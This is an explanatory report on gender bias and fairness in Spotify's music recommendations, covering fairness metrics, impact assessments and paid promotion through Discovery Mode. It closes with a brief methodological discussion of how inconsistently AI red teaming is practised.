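The researchers then looked at 200,000 paying listeners in the United States over 28 days in 2018. Listeners who heard a larger share of women in recommended playlists also tended to play more music by women when they chose for themselves. The relationship was stronger for men than for women, and stronger for listeners under 30 than for those over 45. Recommendations may broaden people's taste, but a recommender also learns from what people choose, so a listener who already likes women artists will be offered more of them. Both shares came from the same 28 days, so it is impossible to say which influenced the other,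 and Epps-Darling and colleagues state that their results are not causal.

They also asked whether the imbalance already exists among the artists who put music on the service. Data curators labelled 1,330 artists by hand from six levels of popularity, each with about ten times the streams of the one below. Women, non-binary artists and mixed groups were more common at the bottom than in the middle, and the share of solo women rose again among the superstars. This suggests that a shortage of women starting out is only part of the explanation, and that something also hinders their progress.

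Gender labels were a weak point throughout. The commercial data put non-binary artists in the same category as artists of unknown gender, so the large-scale analysis left them out. The curators could find no information on at least 300 other artists. Labelling people who have not stated their gender leads to mistakes, and asking everyone would mean collecting sensitive data. Epps-Darling and colleagues therefore thought it more useful to repeat the comparison over time than to aim for exact figures.

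All three researchers had ties to Spotify, which makes an outside test valuable. Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, had no access to Spotify's systems and instead ran standard recommendation algorithms on two public datasets from the music site Last.fm. They measured "bias disparity", the relative change between a group's share of what people had listened to and its share of what the algorithm recommended:

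bias disparity = (share recommended − share in listening history) ÷ share in listening history

If men made up 80 per cent of a group's listening history and 88 per cent of its recommendations, the disparity would be 0.08 ÷ 0.80, or +10 per cent. In both datasets, every algorithm increased the already high share of men, and the one that simply recommended the most popular artists increased it most. When Shakespeare and colleagues selected only listeners who strongly preferred women artists, the algorithms favoured women instead. They concluded that recommenders can pass on and amplify an existing preference, and found no evidence that recommenders create a new one. The test of listeners who preferred women was small, with about 100 people in one dataset and 400 in the other, and the researchers could identify the gender of less than a third of the artists.

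Applied to Spotify's overall figures, the same formula gives about +8 per cent for women and mixed groups, the opposite direction. The studies do not necessarily contradict each other, because Shakespeare and colleagues tested algorithms by themselves, while Spotify's programmed streams included playlists made by human editors, some of whom may have set out to include more women. The Spotify comparison therefore cannot show that an algorithm alone would do the same. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because Bauer and Ferraro later reported in *Music recommendation algorithms are unfair to female artists* (2021) that a widely used algorithm was more likely to pick music by men. They also proposed a simple way to give women more exposure.

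### Choosing a fairness metric

Women's share of streams is a fairness metric, a number that shows how evenly a system treats or serves different groups. Researchers have proposed dozens of others. In *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (2022), Jessie Smith, then a doctoral student at the University of Colorado Boulder, and Lex Beattie, then at Spotify, warned that a team in a hurry might "just choose one" without knowing whether it measured the harm they were worried about.

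To help people choose a fairness metric, Smith, Beattie and Cramer collected metrics from 24 papers and arranged them in a decision tree in *Scoping fairness objectives and identifying fairness metrics for recommender systems* (2023). They left out papers that assumed someone already knew the correct ranking, because a large recommender rarely has one. Smith's doctoral dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), describes how the tree works. The user first chooses between fairness to consumers, such as listeners, and fairness to providers, such as musicians, and then between comparing groups and comparing similar individuals. For groups of providers, the user also decides whether to look at one group or several, and whether to measure how many items each group has in the recommendations or how highly the system ranks them. Each path ends in a specific aim and a list of metrics that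 fit it.

An invented example shows why these choices matter. A playlist has ten tracks, the first five by men and the last five by women. A metric that counts tracks gives women 50 per cent. But many listeners stop before the end. Suppose the attention a track receives is proportional to 1 divided by its position, so the first track gets a weight of 1, the second ½ and the tenth ⅒. The men's tracks then have a total weight of 2.28 and the women's 0.65, so women receive 22 per cent of the attention.

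The result also depends on the standard of comparison. If 22 per cent of the music a listener usually chooses is by women, a metric that compares recommendations with past taste would show no bias in that second figure. Both calculations are correct, but the team still has to decide whether it owes musicians equal places, equal attention or attention in line with existing demand.

Smith and colleagues tested the tree in 15 interviews with people who worked on recommendations at Spotify. Each participant chose a familiar system, described a harm it might cause, and used the tree to look for a way to measure that harm. Often several paths seemed equally suitable. Participants were uncomfortable choosing alone and wanted help from product managers, user researchers or a fairness expert. One engineer, unsure whether to measure distribution or ranking, called it "not just an ML problem, but also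 a product decision". Another participant said that at a previous employer, whichever engineer wrote the code had ended up making such decisions.

The tree can clarify the options, but using it does not give an engineer the authority to choose between the interests of listeners and musicians. The interviews took place at one company and explored what people found difficult. They did not test whether teams that used the tree got better metrics, and Smith describes the tree as a starting point for further design.

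### Arguing for fairness in business terms

Garcia-Gathright and colleagues advised people who wanted time for this work to present it as a way to improve quality and perform better in more markets. The work has to compete with other items on a roadmap, and they found a specific business goal more persuasive than a general appeal to the importance of bias. The danger of this approach is that a company will fix only the biases that cost it money. The 2019 tutorial offered a wider choice of arguments for different audiences, including a better product for more people, social responsibility and reputation, law and policy, and competition.

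The business argument for reducing bias works well when listeners, artists and the company have the same interests. In voice search, for example, all three benefit when a listener finds the song they asked for. The argument is weaker for bias against women artists. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites user studies in which people often preferred gender-biased recommendations even after learning of the bias. A company that cared only about listeners' immediate satisfaction would have little reason to change those recommendations.

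In her part of the tutorial, Cramer suggested narrowing this gap by measuring long-term effects, since gaining a lifelong fan is worth more to an artist than being recommended once. This helps only if fairness eventually improves the results being measured. Otherwise, the case for fairness has to rest on law or on responsibility to the people affected.

In 2022, Yan and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who built recommenders at seven large, unnamed technology companies. All 11 said that their company had a fairness or responsible AI team, but each spent 10 per cent or less of their own time on fairness. One said that the harm caused by a former employer's platform was "not so 'bad'", so there was no incentive to spend more.

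Many of the obstacles from 2018 remained. Participants found published metrics hard to adapt and typically wrote more than five new ones per project. Half had trouble reusing their own company's earlier metrics because nobody had documented them properly. The fairness team usually joined only once a model was in live testing, when changes were harder to make, and sometimes commented on designs already out of date. The abstract of a Spotify conference talk from the same year, *Challenges in Translating Research to Practice for Evaluating Fairness and Bias* (2022), still described how to evaluate a system for harm as the most important unanswered question.

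Participants got on much better with their companies' lawyers, who became involved at the start and gave clear answers. This is partly because a lawyer can forbid the use of a certain kind of data, whereas a fairness team may have to explain a trade-off with no agreed solution. But companies could involve fairness teams earlier, for example through company-wide impact assessments.

Eleven interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and people who agree to discuss fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Yan and colleagues also interviewed only technical staff. The fairness teams might have explained their late arrival differently.

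## Impact assessments at Spotify and the case for practical AI safety

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review in which the people responsible for a system record whom it may affect, how, and what they will do about it. Spotify had introduced these assessments across the company by 2022. The main account of the process is Spotify's *Lessons Learned from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in Practice*, a September 2022 post on its engineering blog.

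The post is unsigned, so its claims are the company's. Cramer led Spotify's responsible AI strategy, and the research listed in the post includes three studies she co-wrote, on assessing bias, voice search and women artists. Spotify did not say who designed the assessments.

### How the assessments worked

Product owners, who decide what a team builds and in what order, carried out the assessments because Spotify believed product teams knew their own systems best. A central team of researchers, data scientists and language-processing specialists developed the methods and helped other teams. Legal and privacy staff made sure the assessments complied with the law and the company's privacy standards.

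Each assessment prompted the owner to review a system, consider how it might affect listeners and creators, and plan any follow-up work. Spotify did not publish the questions, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding they were. The 2018 checklist gives some idea of what a team might ask, but Spotify did not say whether the assessments drew on it.

The planned work went onto the product's roadmap, and people elsewhere in the company could see the results. Work on bias still had to compete with new features, but the person who set the priorities had now also identified the problem, and others would notice if nothing was done.

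Spotify compared its assessments to maps that showed where a team needed more guidance, a deeper technical assessment or an external review. It stated that they were "not meant to serve as formal code audits", which would examine the program itself. This approach can cover many systems quickly, but it can miss problems that the product owner does not know about. For example, a questionnaire might not have revealed the voice search failures that Springer and Cramer found in usage records.

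In less than a year, Spotify assessed more than a hundred systems that contribute to its recommendations, or about two a week. It credited the work with several changes:

- formal programmes of work that improved recommendations and search
- better data for tracking the platform's effects
- less use of data that products did not need
- extra safeguards against unintended amplification, in which a recommender spreads something more widely than anyone meant it to
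- help with the company's efforts against dangerous, deceptive and sensitive content

Two of these changes can conflict. Collecting less data protects privacy, but without some data on artists' gender, a company cannot check whether it recommends women less often.

Spotify also drew five lessons from the process:

1. Turning principles into practice takes continual investment, because products and algorithms keep changing.
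2. One team cannot do the work alone, so every team has to understand its own part in it.
3. There is no single "Spotify algorithm", and changing one system may not have the intended effect.
4. Evaluation needs people from both inside and outside the company.
5. People in different fields and departments need help understanding one another, and many problems have no purely technical solution.

The third lesson implies that even a hundred separate assessments can miss problems that arise when systems are combined. In voice search, the speech recogniser and the search engine each worked reasonably well, but together they made some songs hard to find, so someone has to examine the combination as well as the parts.

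Cramer's team also advised teams launching products such as the AI DJ on the company's fairness and safety goals. Music editors used generative AI to help produce the DJ's commentary. Commentary can be false or offensive even when the choice of song is good, which is a risk that an ordinary playlist does not have. In the 2023 interview with Spotify, Cramer did not say whether the DJ had gone through an assessment or what its closed test had found.

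### Can a company judge its own recommendations?

The 2022 post is good evidence that Spotify set up a process and used it widely, but much weaker evidence that the process worked. Spotify did not name the systems it had assessed, compare outcomes before and after the changes, or include an outside audit. Readers cannot tell how many assessments led to a change, or whether any led the company to abandon a profitable feature.

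A more basic objection is that a company's own staff cannot fully judge recommendations that earn the company money. Much of the support comes from a literature review that the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned after a parliamentary inquiry into music streaming. In the review, *The impact of algorithmically driven recommendation systems on music consumption and production*, Hesmondhalgh, Campos Valverde and colleagues (2023) observed that commercial goals still largely determine what streaming services select and recommend, and that research on bias either relied on simulations with limited data or came from companies' own employees, using data that other researchers could not obtain.

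One of the inquiry's concerns was a scheme Spotify had announced in 2020, in which rights holders could have music promoted if they let Spotify keep part of the money it owed them. Spotify still runs such a scheme, called Discovery Mode. Spotify explains on its page *Understanding recommendations on Spotify*, updated in March 2026, that artists and labels can select songs to prioritise. These songs become more likely to appear in personalised listening sessions, and Spotify charges a commission on streams in the areas where the feature is active, which do not include editorial playlists. Spotify says it recommends only songs a listener will probably enjoy and takes note when listeners lose interest.

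In *Dance to My Tune!*, the economists Gambato and Sandrini (2025) built a mathematical model of the incentives this creates, in which one platform pays royalties to two competing labels. Listeners can choose songs themselves, which takes effort, or let the platform choose. The platform saves money by playing more music from the cheaper label. If the selection moves too far from what listeners want, they make more effort to choose for themselves and will pay less for the service, which limits how far the platform can shift toward that label. A discount on royalties makes it worthwhile to shift further.

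The platform always gains from Discovery Mode in this model, and listeners always have to do more work to get the music they want. The label with the cheaper music gains if the discount brings promotion it would not otherwise have had, but it can lose if it has to offer a discount just to keep the promotion it already had. The model assumes a monopoly that knows its listeners' tastes, so it shows how a platform could profit from biased recommendations but does not measure how biased Spotify's are.

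Genevieve Capolongo, a subscriber, sued Spotify in November 2025, alleging that Discovery Mode was a modern form of payola, the practice of paying for airplay, and that Spotify misled users by calling the results "personalized". Spotify called the suit "nonsense", Music Business Worldwide reported at the time. A federal judge in New York later sent the case to arbitration and dismissed the class-action claims, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit*. That ruling did not settle whether Spotify had misled anyone.

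Discovery Mode is a difficult case for internal assessment because the skew is deliberate. In their 2018 paper, Cramer and her co-authors separated intended skews from unintended or unfair ones, and Spotify's post describes the central team's job as dealing with "unintended harmful outcomes". Hesmondhalgh and colleagues criticised the 2018 distinction, arguing that outcomes matter more than intentions and that it may be more useful to ask which biases are avoidable. By that standard, paid promotion deserves the same scrutiny as a fault in the search engine. A product owner can correct a fault, but probably has much less power over a feature that the company sells.

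Spotify's reply is its fourth lesson, that internal assessments should work alongside external audits by academics, industry and civil society groups. Internal staff have the advantage of seeing data that outsiders cannot. Hesmondhalgh and colleagues valued Cramer's study of women artists because it used such data, on the behaviour of real listeners. They also cited research commissioned by Spotify which found that algorithmic recommendations made people's listening less diverse. Research with ties to a company can therefore produce results unflattering to it.

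However, external review answers the objection only if the reviewers are independent and have enough information to disagree with the company. Spotify received feedback on the assessments from its Safety Advisory Council, a group of outside experts. Such advice is different from an audit, and Spotify did not say whether the council could inspect data, choose which systems to examine or publish its own conclusions.

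### Changing more than the algorithm

Even a well-informed reviewer has to decide what a company should change. Cramer addressed this question in a paper with Michael Ekstrand of Drexel University, Lex Beattie of Spotify and Maria Soledad Pera of Delft University of Technology. The paper covers search engines and recommender systems and focuses on the people who use them, whereas much of Cramer's earlier work on fairness concerned musicians.

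In *Not Just Algorithms* (2024), Ekstrand, Beattie and colleagues observed that fairness research usually tries to fix a problem by changing the algorithm. They proposed a wider search in three stages, with a "map" of options for each. A team first decides which effect on people it wants to improve or prevent, then chooses how to measure it, and finally looks for the most suitable place to intervene. Possible interventions include changes to data, algorithms and design, and to how a company sets priorities, evaluates its work and develops new products.

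Ekstrand and colleagues give the example of a child who searches for "Sven movie". The child probably wants *Frozen*, which has a reindeer called Sven. A search engine trained mainly on adults' behaviour might treat "sven" as a misspelling of "seven" and return *Se7en*, a violent film about a serial killer. They used this only as an illustration, but it is a good case to take through all three stages.

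The team would first have to choose a goal, such as helping children find what they are looking for or protecting them from unsuitable material. An empty results page would achieve the second goal but not the first, so a team that cares about both needs to state both.

The next step is measurement. The team could compare children as a group with adults, and test the spelling correction, the ranking of results or the whole search. Suppose it tests the whole search and finds that adults get what they want 90 per cent of the time and children 50 per cent. It could measure fairness by the difference between the two rates, or by the sum of their logarithms, where a higher sum is better. The table applies both measures to these invented figures.

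| | Adults' success | Children's success | Difference | Sum of natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 90% | 50% | 40 points | −0.80 |
| Search improves for children | 90% | 70% | 20 points | −0.46 |
| Search gets worse for adults | 50% | 50% | 0 points | −1.39 |

The difference is smallest when search gets worse for adults, although this doesn't help children. The sum of logarithms is highest when children's results improve. It also rises more when the group that is doing worse improves. Raising children from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.18, while raising adults from 90 to 100 per cent adds only 0.11. Ekstrand and colleagues preferred this kind of measure for users because one person's good search result takes nothing away from another person. This reasoning would not apply to musicians competing for places in a playlist.

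The team could then stop the software from correcting "sven", which would be quick but solve only this problem. It could train the search engine on more searches by children, which would help with other queries but require sensitive data. A children's mode with pictures to choose from would reduce the need for spelling, and if a parent switched it on, the software would not have to guess anyone's age. The company could also test children's searches regularly and set aside time to fix the faults it found, or build a separate service for children. It might be sensible to fix the spelling fault immediately, introduce a children's mode and use regular tests to check whether it worked.

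The right choice depends on the law, costs, existing contracts, available staff and the kind of harm. Another example in the paper is a person who keeps seeing baby products after losing a pregnancy. More accurate predictions based on past shopping could make this worse. A control that lets people stop a whole category of recommendations might help more, though a grieving person would have to find and use it. Spotify has similar controls, which let listeners hide a song or exclude a playlist from the record of their tastes.

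Changing one part of a system may also fail because another part undoes the improvement. Ekstrand and colleagues cited research on online job ads that found that advertisers who tried to reach men and women equally could still get an unequal audience because of how the platform distributed the ads. Their maps synthesize existing research, and they did not test whether teams using the maps made better decisions. They also acknowledged that researchers still know little about how to choose among interventions.

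### Why principles for safer AI are hard to apply

Cramer took these concerns beyond music and search in "Safe(r) AI", her online seminar of February 2026. No recording appears to be public, so the main evidence of what she argued is her abstract for Digital Futures. It describes safety teams in industry and organisations in wider society as "increasingly under pressure", without specifying the source of the pressure. It names three obstacles to applying widely accepted principles: published methods do not fit every field, organisations are difficult to change, and professional communities are poorly connected. Cramer has made no known public statement on catastrophic or existential risk from AI.

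She also saw significant differences in how research and professional communities discussed AI. She planned to compare the San Francisco Bay Area with Europe, where there was a growing push for technological autonomy from other regions. The abstract gives no examples of the differences, but it presents them as a practical matter for education and collaboration between researchers.

The difficulty of transferring methods is easier to document. When ready-made software for measuring fairness first appeared, Spotify's researchers and product teams tested which tools would work with its recommender systems, and found that the tools needed further development to be useful in practice. Sometimes a measure also means something different in another field. News researchers measure fragmentation, or how little the stories shown to different people overlap, because citizens may need some shared information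 to take part in democratic debate. On a music service, low overlap may simply mean that people have different tastes.

Cramer's most specific complaint in the abstract was about AI red teaming, which means testing an AI system by trying to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour. She wrote that it lacked standardised approaches and left teams uncertain how to evaluate their systems properly. In an earlier lecture in Heidelberg, she had made much the same point about assessing algorithmic bias.

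Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) share this view in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They wrote that the field had no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming, and that companies concentrated too much on faults in individual models and too little on the products, users and organisations around them. They proposed an approach that covers a system's whole life, from the first decision about whether AI is needed to the system's retirement. They based their argument on earlier literature and experience in cybersecurity, and did not test whether the wider approach prevents more harm.

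In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of inconsistency. They interviewed 22 people who create or evaluate the collections of prompts that red teams use to test language models. Some interviewees treated the task as open exploration and others as classification, depending partly on their professional background. The researchers also compared four well-known datasets and found different definitions of harm. One relied on people's preferences between answers, another on whether a model broke its own safety constraints, and another on a fixed list of categories such as violence and hate. Two companies could therefore both report that they had red-teamed a model after testing for quite different things.

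Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners' ideas of risk often led them to overlook who was using a system and in what setting. The search for "Sven movie" shows the same problem, since a result acceptable for an adult is unsuitable for a child. A standard list of prompts would make models easier to compare, but it would not solve this problem if it left out who the user was.

A rigid standard could also discourage teams from looking for failures that nobody had anticipated. Majumdar and colleagues suggested that teams could structure and automate much of the routine testing while leaving room for people to question the assumptions behind a system. They also wanted organisations to record each problem, decide how urgent it was, fix it and check that the fix had not caused another. Spotify's assessments had a similar purpose when they put problems on a product's roadmap, but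 the company did not publish evidence of how often teams completed the work.
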